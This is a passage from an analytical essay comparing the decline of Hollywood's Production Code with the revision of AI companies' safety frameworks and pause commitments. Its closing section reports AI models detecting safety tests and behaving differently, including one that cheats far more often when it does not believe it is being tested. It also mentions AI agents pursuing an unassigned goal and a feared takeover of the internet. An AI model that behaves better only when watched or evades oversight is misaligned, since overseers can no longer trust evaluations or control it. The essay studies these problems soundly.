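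Billy Wilder's *Some Like It Hot* (1959) almost certainly had the Code's approval, although writers sometimes add it to this list. The Take's *How did "Some Like it Hot" challenge gender norms and censorship rules* describes it as made without that approval. But United Artists had rejoined the association in 1957, and when the Legion complained about the film, Geoffrey Shurlock, Breen's successor at the PCA, defended it by pointing out that characters had dressed as the opposite sex since Shakespeare. He would hardly have done so if his office had refused the seal. The film earned far more than either of Preminger's, but it is evidence that the PCA had become more lenient rather than that a studio had defied it.

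### The arithmetic of defection

A studio obeys as long as the forbidden scenes would add less profit than it would lose in theatres that refuse the film. In the earlier example, a film brought in 100 with a seal but only 62.5 without one, because half the market refused it. If the film costs 60 to make, defying Breen cuts the profit from 40 to 2.5.

That was the position before 1948. Now suppose the studios have lost their theatres, and only a tenth of the market refuses a film without the seal. The forbidden scenes still raise takings by a quarter wherever the film plays, so it brings in 90 × 1.25 = 112.5. After costs of 60, the profit is 52.5, and the studio is better off without the seal.

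In 1950 no studio could be sure how theatres would react to a film without a seal. Suppose a studio thinks there is a 60% chance that they will refuse it, as before. Its expected takings without a seal are (60% × 62.5) + (40% × 112.5) = 82.5. That is less than the 100 it would take with a seal, so it obeys. Then a competitor releases an unsealed film, and most theatres book it. The studio now puts the chance of refusal at 20%. Its expected takings without a seal rise to (20% × 62.5) + (80% × 112.5) = 102.5, so it can now expect to earn more by defying the Code.

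The theatres would have behaved in the same way before and after the competitor's film. Only the studio's expectations changed. In this example, it defects once it puts the chance of refusal below 25%. This may be why five years passed between the *Paramount* ruling and *The Moon Is Blue*, but only six months between that film and RKO's *The French Line*. (Hughes owned RKO and had never needed much encouragement.)

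A low-budget film makes a good first test because the company can afford the loss if it fails. The first companies to defect also got publicity that later ones could not count on, since audiences wanted to see what the censors had refused and would have been less curious about the tenth such film. *The Moon Is Blue* therefore probably profited more from going without a seal than an ordinary studio film would have.

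### Which loss mattered most

Losing their theatres seems to have mattered most. The big studios had quarrelled with Breen since 1934, through good years and bad, but they almost always gave in when he refused a seal. *The Moon Is Blue* opened three and a half years after Paramount gave up its theatres.

*Burstyn* came thirteen months before *The Moon Is Blue* opened, so the dates alone can't separate the effects of the two rulings. But the film was profitable even though three states banned it. United Artists could survive two years without Kansas, but it would have struggled to survive without most of the first-run theatres in the large cities. Attendance had been falling since 1946, but no big studio gave up the seal in response during the first years of the decline.

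Loew's complicates this explanation. It showed *The Man with the Golden Arm* before it had fully separated from Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer, so common ownership did not guarantee that a theatre would enforce the Code. But the company was already under a court order to separate from its theatres. In 1942, while the antitrust suit was pending, the association had also apparently dropped its penalty for showing unsealed films. So the case had been weakening enforcement before any studio gave up a theatre, and the shortage of films then made it expensive for theatres to refuse unsealed ones.

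Most big studios went on seeking seals for their own films into the 1960s, long after theatres had stopped insisting on them, because they still had to consider the Legion, the remaining state boards and their reputations. Losing their theatres allowed the studios to defect, but they did so gradually, as their other reasons to obey weakened.

### What supports the AI frameworks

The AI frameworks have never had anything like the studios' theatres to support them. They depend on the new state and European laws, on what employees and customers expect, and on the leading companies' belief that they can exercise some restraint without falling behind.

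Legal support for AI safety commitments is getting stronger, whereas legal support for Hollywood's Code was getting weaker by 1952. California already enforces what large developers write in their frameworks, and New York will begin in January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing. If that continues, AI companies will have more reason to keep their promises, or at least to have made some they can cite.

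In his November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many of the people the company hires are attracted by a particular safety practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls the general idea a "Race to the Top".

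This is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, but it works only for practices that applicants can see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, and that other companies would then misjudge what recruits value. His deeper objection is that Anthropic tries to lead the industry in order to influence it, which makes its competitors hurry as well. He considers even Anthropic's standards far too low, so he doesn't think the better practices justify the extra speed.

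Limited competition is the support for voluntary commitments that is most likely to fail. Amodei says that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company with a three-month lead that spends six weeks on additional safeguards gives up about half of that lead, and a company three months behind may see those six weeks as its chance to catch up.

### Chinese and open-weight models

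The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December.

Foreign films competed less directly with Hollywood than open-weight models do with closed ones. *Bicycle Thieves* was in Italian, and few people who wanted a Hollywood musical would have accepted it as a substitute. An open-weight model can do much of the same work as a closed one, often more cheaply, and a business can run it on its own computers. A closed developer that adds an inconvenient safeguard therefore risks losing customers to a product that anyone can modify.

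If Raschka is right, the short gap also limits what one company can achieve by holding a model back. Suppose it withholds a model for six months because of a dangerous ability, and an open-weight model with the same ability appears after three. For the remaining three months, the company loses sales even though the public already has access to the ability. Some frameworks include a competitor clause for this, which lets the company relax its safeguards if rivals go ahead without equivalent ones.

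This argument has limits. An overall estimate of the gap may not hold for every ability, and an open model could be further behind on the one a safeguard is meant to restrict. Even a short delay can be useful. While Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, selected organisations could repair their software, and those repairs still help when other models catch up. But a threshold that requires a long delay, rather than a filter or better security, is much harder to justify commercially when the gap is this short.

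### Antitrust law and joint restraint

If all the leading American companies slowed down together, none would fall behind the others. But the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise by several developers not to train larger models for six months would look a lot like an agreement to limit output.

Judge Bright accepted the association's moral purpose as a justification for its members' agreement not to distribute unsealed films. AI companies should not count on a court accepting a similar justification from them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering could endanger the public. The Court held that an industry may not defend such an agreement by arguing that competition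 is itself harmful, even when safety is at stake.

Agreements on technical standards have a better chance in court, because judges usually weigh their benefits against the harm to competition. Companies could probably agree on how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, but agreeing on when each may release its next model would be much riskier. Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

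A company can legally slow down alone, which is the most expensive way to do it, but it needs government help to slow down with its competitors. The Hollywood studios, by contrast, built a joint enforcement system first, and the government later took apart the theatre ownership that system depended on.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Several events of 2026 are evidence against the idea that competition inevitably weakens voluntary commitments. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not go as far as asking their employers to slow down.

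In September Amodei called for an actual slowdown, for two main reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also thought the Hugging Face breach showed how a group of AI agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

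He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about those dangers. Current models can do both, which makes extra time to study them more valuable. This argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company that spent those three years catching up with OpenAI.

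Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed Amodei's call. Such agreement is unusual among competitors, but it did not commit any of them to slowing down first. A studio head in 1932 could also have said sincerely that he would make cleaner films if everyone else did. These statements are useful evidence that the companies would accept a common rule, but they give little reason to expect any company to hold back without one.

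Anthropic's decision in November is better evidence, because it meant a later product, which new shareholders do not usually welcome. Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Lotz reports that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading.

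The delay probably did little to slow the field. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A small effect makes sense, because other companies continue training and Anthropic continues its smaller experiments. But Anthropic's main stated reasons for waiting were security and alignment, and the delay could help with both even if it hardly slows the field.

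Amodei's proposed law would go further than Anthropic has gone alone. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for that kind of research. The difference is a rough measure of how much more restraint Amodei thinks a company can accept when its competitors face the same rule. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first.

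One company's restraint could change its rivals' expectations, just as *The Moon Is Blue* did. If Anthropic waits six weeks and keeps its customers, its rivals will learn that waiting hurts business less than they feared, but if it loses many customers because of the delay, they will learn that they were right not to wait. OpenAI followed Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators within about two months, though on weaker terms. It is too early to know whether anyone will match the training delay.

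## How the rules were rewritten and replaced

A rule can change because its owner edits the text or because the people applying it read the same words more strictly or more loosely. Hollywood's trade association usually loosened a clause in the Production Code only after studios had begun to defy it. AI companies edit their safety frameworks much more often, sometimes changing a clause before anyone has had to apply it.

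### The Code's revisions, 1951 to 1966

The first important change of the 1950s made the Code stricter. In 1946 the association had relaxed its ban on showing the drug trade, which let Columbia make *To the Ends of the Earth* (1948), about an American agent hunting opium smugglers. In 1951 the association restored the full ban, added abortion to the forbidden subjects and discouraged suicide as a way of resolving a plot. The stricter text made the system look stronger, but the association was losing its power to enforce the rules because Paramount and RKO had already given up their theatres.

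The association loosened the Code in December 1956, a year after the PCA refused a seal to *The Man with the Golden Arm*. Films could now deal with drug addiction, prostitution, kidnapping and childbirth, within limits. They could hint at abortion if they condemned it and never used the word. The ban on interracial relationships had gone by then, and the new text included an instruction not to incite bigotry. Homosexuality stayed forbidden until October 1961, when the association allowed films to treat it with "care, discretion and restraint". United Artists then released William Wyler's *The Children's Hour* under its own title, twenty-five years after he had made the disguised version, *These Three*.

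The two films Otto Preminger had released without seals both received them in 1961, for different reasons. *The Man with the Golden Arm* had broken a specific clause, which the association had to rewrite before the film could qualify. Joseph Breen's office had objected to *The Moon Is Blue* because it treated seduction lightly. The Code still said, in much the same terms, that seduction was no subject for comedy, but the reviewers had changed their minds. A history that lists only the Code's amendments would miss such changes in how reviewers applied it.

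In 1965 the association approved a film with bare breasts without changing its ban on nudity. Sidney Lumet's *The Pawnbroker* is about a Holocaust survivor who keeps a shop in Harlem. A woman undresses in front of him, and he remembers his wife in a concentration camp brothel. Breen's successor, Geoffrey Shurlock, refused the film a seal. The association's board overruled him by six votes to three, on condition that the producers shorten the scenes, and called the film a "special and unique case". The producers' jury had excused *A Farewell to Arms* on similar grounds in 1932, but Will Hays then intervened and demanded cuts, whereas nobody intervened after the board's decision in 1965. The board said it was setting no precedent, but any producer with a serious film and a nude scene now knew to ask for the same exception.

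The next request came from Warner Bros. for *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* (1966), an adaptation of Edward Albee's play about a married couple who insult each other through a drunken night. Jack Valenti, a former aide to President Johnson, had just become head of the association. Valenti later said he spent three hours bargaining with Jack Warner over the dialogue. Warner gave up the word "screw" and kept "hump the hostess". The board granted another exemption. Warner Bros. also contractually barred theatres from admitting anyone under eighteen without a parent, a condition that proved more important than the change to the dialogue.

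That September the association replaced the long Code with about ten general standards. Most were worded in terms of "restraint" or "care", whereas the old clauses had named what a film could not show. One standard, that films should not justify evil, preserved a little of the old idea of compensating moral value. The PCA could label a film "Suggested for Mature Audiences", but theatres did not have to turn anyone away. The new text was loose enough to allow almost any film, yet three months later the PCA refused to approve *Blow-Up*, and Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer released it anyway.

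The Code went twenty-six years before its first large revision. The association replaced the text ten years later and gave up the Code two years after that. Change sped up partly because each exception made the next refusal harder to defend. After *The Pawnbroker* was granted an exception for nudity, a reviewer who objected to nudity in another film could no longer just cite the clause, and had to explain why that film deserved an exception less than *The Pawnbroker* did.

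### From a seal to a label

On one day in April 1968, the Supreme Court decided two cases about what the law could keep from children. In *Ginsberg v. New York*, it upheld the conviction of a shopkeeper who had sold a sixteen-year-old magazines that adults could legally buy. In *Interstate Circuit v. Dallas*, it struck down a city's system for classifying films because the standards were too vague. Together the decisions meant that cities could restrict children's access to films if they wrote the rules precisely enough. Valenti wanted the industry to have its own system before cities passed such rules.

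The ratings began on 1 November 1968. A film could be G, for everyone; M, for mature audiences (now PG); R, which children under sixteen could see only with a parent or guardian; or X, which they could not see at all. A panel still watched films before release, but the worst it could now give a film was an X. A producer who disliked the rating could cut the film, appeal, or release it unrated.

The Code had restricted what films could contain for all audiences. The ratings system instead left parents to decide whether a particular child should see a film. The theatre owners' association helped run the system because its members had to check ages at the door, which they did unevenly. When the Federal Trade Commission sent unaccompanied children aged thirteen to sixteen to buy tickets for R-rated films, 46% succeeded in 2000 and 24% in 2013.

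A label can still work as a ban if enough businesses refuse to handle the product. The association had not trademarked the X, so pornographers applied it to their own films, and many newspapers and theatres then refused anything X-rated. Studios often required directors by contract to deliver an R-rated film, so directors had to cut whatever the panel objected to, much as they had under Breen. The association replaced X with NC-17 in 1990, but many theatres avoided NC-17 films too.

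### Ratings creep

"Ratings creep" is the gradual increase in what a film can contain at a given rating. Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota of the Harvard School of Public Health published the best-known study of it in 2004. They compared the ratings the association gave about 1,900 films between 1992 and 2003 with scores from Kids-in-Mind and Screen It, two services that describe films for parents. If the association's standards had been stable, the average score within each rating would have stayed roughly level.

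PG and PG-13 films became more violent. Sexual content increased in PG, PG-13 and R films, and profanity increased in PG-13 and R films. Thompson said at the time that new PG-13 films were approaching what R films had been in 1992.

The study's findings depend on the two services having kept their standards steady. The study would overstate the creep if their reviewers had become more sensitive over the decade, and understate it if they had become used to violence, as the association's raters may have.

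Later researchers avoided this problem by coding the films themselves. Priya Nalkur and colleagues (2010) examined 855 of the most popular films from 1950 to 2006. They found that explicit violence had spread into PG-13, while explicit sex stayed mostly in R. Brad Bushman and colleagues (2013) divided 945 popular films from 1950 to 2012 into five-minute segments and counted those with gun violence. The rate in PG-13 films had more than tripled since 1985, the first full year of that rating, and by 2012 it was higher than in R films. The evidence for creep is therefore much stronger for violence than for sex.

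This drift could happen without anyone at the association deciding on it. Suppose the raters accept a PG-13 film if it is at most 5% more violent than the most violent one they passed last year, and some studio reaches that limit every year. After twenty years, the limit would be about 2.7 times (1.05²⁰) the original. The figures are invented, but they show how far a standard can move when raters compare each case with the last one, even if every step looks reasonable. Studios had good reason to push the limit, since teenagers could buy their own tickets for a PG-13 film. Comparing each new film with a fixed set from 1984 would have made the drift obvious.

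### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy several times before making its largest change, version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions presented the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready.

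The pause commitment had always included a competitor clause. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version broadened the clause so that Anthropic might lower its protections if another company had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then press the American government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote, and Anthropic did little to correct people who thought the promise was unconditional.

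Version 3.0 drops the language that implied a pause and divides the policy into two lists:

- **What Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do.** At its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, it will keep at least the ASL-3 protections, including the classifiers and access controls it already uses.
- **What it recommends for the whole industry.** This includes security that could stop a government from stealing a model's weights, and a "strong argument" that a highly capable model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will try to advance these recommendations but does not promise to follow them alone.

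Anthropic also changed its starting point for future safeguards. It used to begin with strict requirements that it could relax if competitors had weaker ones. Now it begins with milder requirements and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguard when the cost is similar.

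Anthropic also changed the list of dangers. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons and divided chemical and biological weapons into known and new kinds. It added "high-stakes sabotage", in which a model with access to sensitive systems manipulates how the company trains or deploys later models. It also removed references to cyberattacks, which the old policy had only kept under assessment. Two months later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

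Anthropic removed the lower of its two thresholds for AI that automates AI research. A model reached that threshold if it could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic would then have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It no longer commits to doing so, although the industry recommendations include something similar. The remaining threshold is a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

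In exchange, Anthropic added two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company calls ambitious but not binding. In Risk Reports, Anthropic explains why it went ahead and assesses the overall risk from its models and their marginal risk, meaning what they add to the danger that other companies' models already create. If it justifies a decision partly by marginal risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. Outside review of heavy redactions is required only for extremely capable models.

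Anthropic published four more versions by July. That month the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to reverse the change on pausing.

### OpenAI's 2025 text and the summer of 2026

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, barred the company from releasing a model that still rated High after safeguards, and from further developing one that still rated Critical. Under the second version, of April 2025, OpenAI rates a model's ability separately from its safeguards, then judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The change is partly one of presentation, since strong safeguards could already lower a rating under the first version.

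The competitor clause was a more substantial addition. It lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause.

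These conditions set a minimum for safeguards, but the least careful developer determines how high it is. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. Someone looking for help with a weapon will probably go to the rival, so OpenAI could truthfully argue that blocking only 90% would add little to the overall risk, and it would still be blocking far more than the rival. If a third company then made the same argument about its own model, it would also be right. Like the film raters, each company would be comparing its case with the most permissive one already allowed.

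The 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the risks OpenAI tracks. In the first version, a model reached Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI now tracks only risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It decided that persuasion did not fit. OpenAI said many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and that it would handle them through its usage policies. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz agreed that society had to respond but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking the risk.

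A year later, legal requirements brought manipulation back into OpenAI's published framework. In May 2026 OpenAI released the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and Europe, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new document covers "harmful manipulation", including interference in elections. It also counts a risk as severe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, a far lower bar than the voluntary framework's. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has not yet set thresholds for it.

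OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework required a halt at the Critical level. AI Lab Watch noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet worked out which safeguards would end that halt. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that GPT-6 Astra might have reached that level.

By then OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said the company's largest planned training run was on hold and promised to revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that much research on Astra and on hacking had also stopped until it could meet a tougher security standard. On 1 September, OpenAI's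 *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was indeed Critical by the 2025 definition, that the large run had restarted four days earlier, and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later. It appears not to have published the new framework yet.

Whether this counted as a halt is debatable, because smaller-scale training continued throughout. But the company did apply much stricter safeguards without changing the text. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring took roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. In 1933 the SRC had also become stricter without new wording, and in both cases the institution had just had a bad scare. Safeguards that depend on the enforcer's judgment can be removed without changing the text, just as they were added,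 which is a good reason for OpenAI to write them down.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause deployment or development, or take further precautions, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. The Future of Life Institute finds that later versions have in effect voided this commitment. But the framework now covers more dangers. Google DeepMind added manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, and the framework now also deals with misaligned models and models used inside the company.

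In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk it could not reduce. Meta replaced the framework in 2026. The institute's reviewers praised the new version for its threat modelling, but one judged that it also weakened Meta's commitment to pausing.

| Company | Earlier promise to stop | What happened to it | What the company added |
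|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready (2023) | Dropped in February 2026 | Sabotage, Risk Reports and a roadmap |
| OpenAI | No further development of a model still Critical after safeguards (2023) | The 2025 text keeps a halt at Critical but lets OpenAI adjust safeguards to a rival's | AI self-improvement as a category of its own |
| Google DeepMind | Put work on hold, or take further precautions, if safeguards are not ready (2024) | In effect voided, according to the Future of Life Institute | Manipulation, misalignment and internal use |
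| Meta | Stop development at a "critical" risk (2025) | Weakened, according to the same institute | Loss of control and fuller threat models |

All four companies weakened their promises to stop or made them more conditional, while widening what they test for or report. A company can accept a new category of danger fairly easily because it means more testing and longer reports, whereas a promise to stop could force it to give up a whole product.

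### The July 2026 index

The finding that four leading companies had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause comes from the Future of Life Institute's summer index. The institute collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026 and gave them to seven reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager. Each reviewer graded only the areas they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. On safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−.

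The institute is not neutral. Axios notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk. One of its indicators is whether a company's leaders endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence. Sneha Revanur, another reviewer, founded Encode, the group that sided with the critics of GPT-5.3-Codex.

None of this weakens the finding on pauses much, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. But the wording groups together rather different changes. OpenAI still has a clause that requires a halt, whereas Anthropic removed its own. The harshest judgment, that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", came from a single reviewer, although the summary attributes it to the reviewers in general. The evidence also stops before OpenAI paused training that summer.

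### Erosion or honesty

One reading of these changes is that competition weakened the promises. The companies made them between September 2023 and February 2025, when no model was close to the higher thresholds and a promise to stop did not yet constrain them. As the thresholds approached, all four companies reduced what they would have to do. Williams and Freund share part of this worry. A company that had promised to pause and then released a dangerous model would have faced a scandal and perhaps regulation. They doubt that a Risk Report admitting high risk would cause the same alarm. Other companies had also modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now copy the retreat without adopting the new reports.

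Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gives the other reading in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. He helped METR develop the original idea and says a voluntary pause was never a main goal. In his account, the policies were meant to get companies to build safeguards quickly, give regulators tested practices to copy, and spread agreement about the risks. METR's 2023 proposal already included an escape clause for a developer whose rivals rushed ahead, as long as the developer admitted that its own work was no longer safe.

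Karnofsky thinks the policy partly achieved its first goal. Anthropic's models became much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons, which he says would not have happened without something like the policy. It worked because the goal was achievable and required many departments to cooperate. The next level seemed to require protection against theft by governments. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing, possibly for years. Staff could either gamble on unlikely solutions or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not take effect soon.

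He also doubts that a pause by one company would have alarmed anyone. Nine months after applying ASL-3 as a precaution, and after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company stopping work in this "grey zone" would seem to be raising a false alarm.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to mostly favour it. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. Using the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk, whether or not that was true. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

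Karnofsky nonetheless disagrees with Williams and Freund about the reason for the change. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's main argument as a collective action problem, in which a careful company loses ground unless its rivals are careful too. Karnofsky writes that he does not think of the race as a coordination problem and that the revision was mainly meant to fix design flaws. If the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be campaigning hard for a law that binds everyone, and Williams and Freund thought in March that it was doing less than its own argument required. Dario Amodei's proposals that autumn partly answered this objection.

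The argument from honesty is convincing for the highest security levels, which Anthropic could not reach alone in time, but much less so for the affirmative case on automated research. Anthropic could have written that case whatever its competitors did, so the danger of falling behind does not explain why it stopped promising to. Williams and Freund list other promises it could have kept, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before releasing a highly capable model.

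The companies' next actions don't fit either reading neatly. Nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI held back its largest run in August. Evidently a leading company can stop some of its work for weeks and survive, so the old promises were not as unrealistic as their critics suggest, at least for short pauses. But Anthropic's delay also shows that a company can remove a commitment from its written policy and still act on it. For now, practice is stricter than the written policy requires, unlike in Hollywood after 1951, when the Code was enforced less strictly than it was written.

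### Whether risk reports work like ratings

Anthropic's change resembles Hollywood's move from the Code to ratings in that each institution gave up a rule about what it would not allow and promised to tell the public more about what it did allow. The ratings worked reasonably well because they reached people who could use them. A parent could read one letter on a poster and keep a child at home, and the choice mostly affected that family.

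Readers can do much less with a Risk Report. The company writes it as a long technical document covering its models together. A customer who finds it alarming can cancel a subscription but remains just as exposed to an engineered disease or a failed power grid. The readers who could change the outcome are legislators, regulators and perhaps investors. Williams and Freund note that California's SB 53 already requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, but receiving a report does not give the state the power to stop a release. If nobody outside the company can act on the information, the company has made its decision more visible but still controls it entirely, whereas the film association had given part of the decision to others.

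OpenAI's handling of Astra looks more like the R rating, because access depends on who the user is. OpenAI released the model to the public but reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers, with access for more security specialists to follow. Accounts it considers risky get a more cautious version. As with an R-rated film, much depends on how well eligibility is checked, but a single criminal who passes as a security researcher could do far more damage than a teenager who sneaks into a violent film.

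Labels for AI could also creep, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Thompson and Yokota needed a decade of scores from independent services to detect creep in the association's ratings. For AI, an evaluator would have to run the same tests every year on every model with a given rating, but even good tests become less useful over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so the test can't show whether next year's "Critical" model is more capable than Astra. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws.

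## Where the comparison fails

Films and AI models differ in ways that affect how long companies will keep promises about them. Some differences favour the AI commitments, while others suggest they will fail sooner than the Production Code did. Film is also only one industry, and chemical manufacturers, nuclear power companies and comic-book publishers have regulated themselves with very different results.

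### Offence and catastrophe

A film that broke the Code might offend people, but the studio could withdraw and re-edit it. By contrast, Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI might become able to produce biological weapons that threaten millions of people.

The Code lost support partly because audiences came to accept what it forbade, and showing a film such as *The Moon Is Blue* caused no deaths. AI commitments are meant to prevent harms such as an engineered epidemic, which will not become acceptable as tastes change. In this respect, the difference should help AI commitments last.

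A company also needs evidence that its restraint is worth the money, and rare disasters provide little. State censors cut films constantly, so a studio that ignored the Code soon saw what that cost. If dropping an AI safeguard creates a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, the company still has an 82% chance of going ten years without one, and all that time the safeguard will look like a waste. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that companies learn quickly about frequent risks but not about rare, catastrophic ones. A disaster could also cost more than the company can pay, which gives it less reason to guard against the worst cases.

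The most likely result is that the AI commitments weaken in years without an accident and that legislators replace them with a law after one. In this respect, the commitments look shorter-lived than the Code.

### Models that notice a test

Joseph Breen's reviewers watched the same film that the public would later see. An AI tester can't assume that a model will behave the same way in public use as it did in a test, because the model may recognise the test and behave differently.

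Britain's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes similar behaviour in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

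Noticing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model, it used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic published almost nothing on whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

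A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 suggests how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and used one test environment, and peralice calls it tentative. But if a company had promised not to release a model that cheats more than 10% of the time, whether it could release Fable 5.2 would depend on whether the test prompt included that sentence.

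*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by OpenAI researchers, reports an error in the opposite direction. It examined how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted the results substantially, with the correct purpose and a false one moving them in opposite directions. This may help explain peralice's result, since the added sentence told Fable 5.2 what the benchmark measured.

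A test can make a model look safer or less safe than it is, so a company may not know which way to correct the result. If tests always made models look safer, the company could compensate by setting a stricter threshold.

An AI model can learn to detect tests and behave differently during them without anybody at the company intending it. Products in other industries have also detected tests. In 2015 American regulators caught Volkswagen using software that detected emissions tests and fully controlled the car's pollution only during them. But Volkswagen's engineers had written that software on purpose, and investigators could find it.

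A commitment with weak tests probably lasts longer on paper, because outsiders can't show that the company has broken it, but it is also less useful. Companies are adding other checks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and use, and audits that deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), based on the British institute's testing, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

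### Faster change and more dangerous defectors

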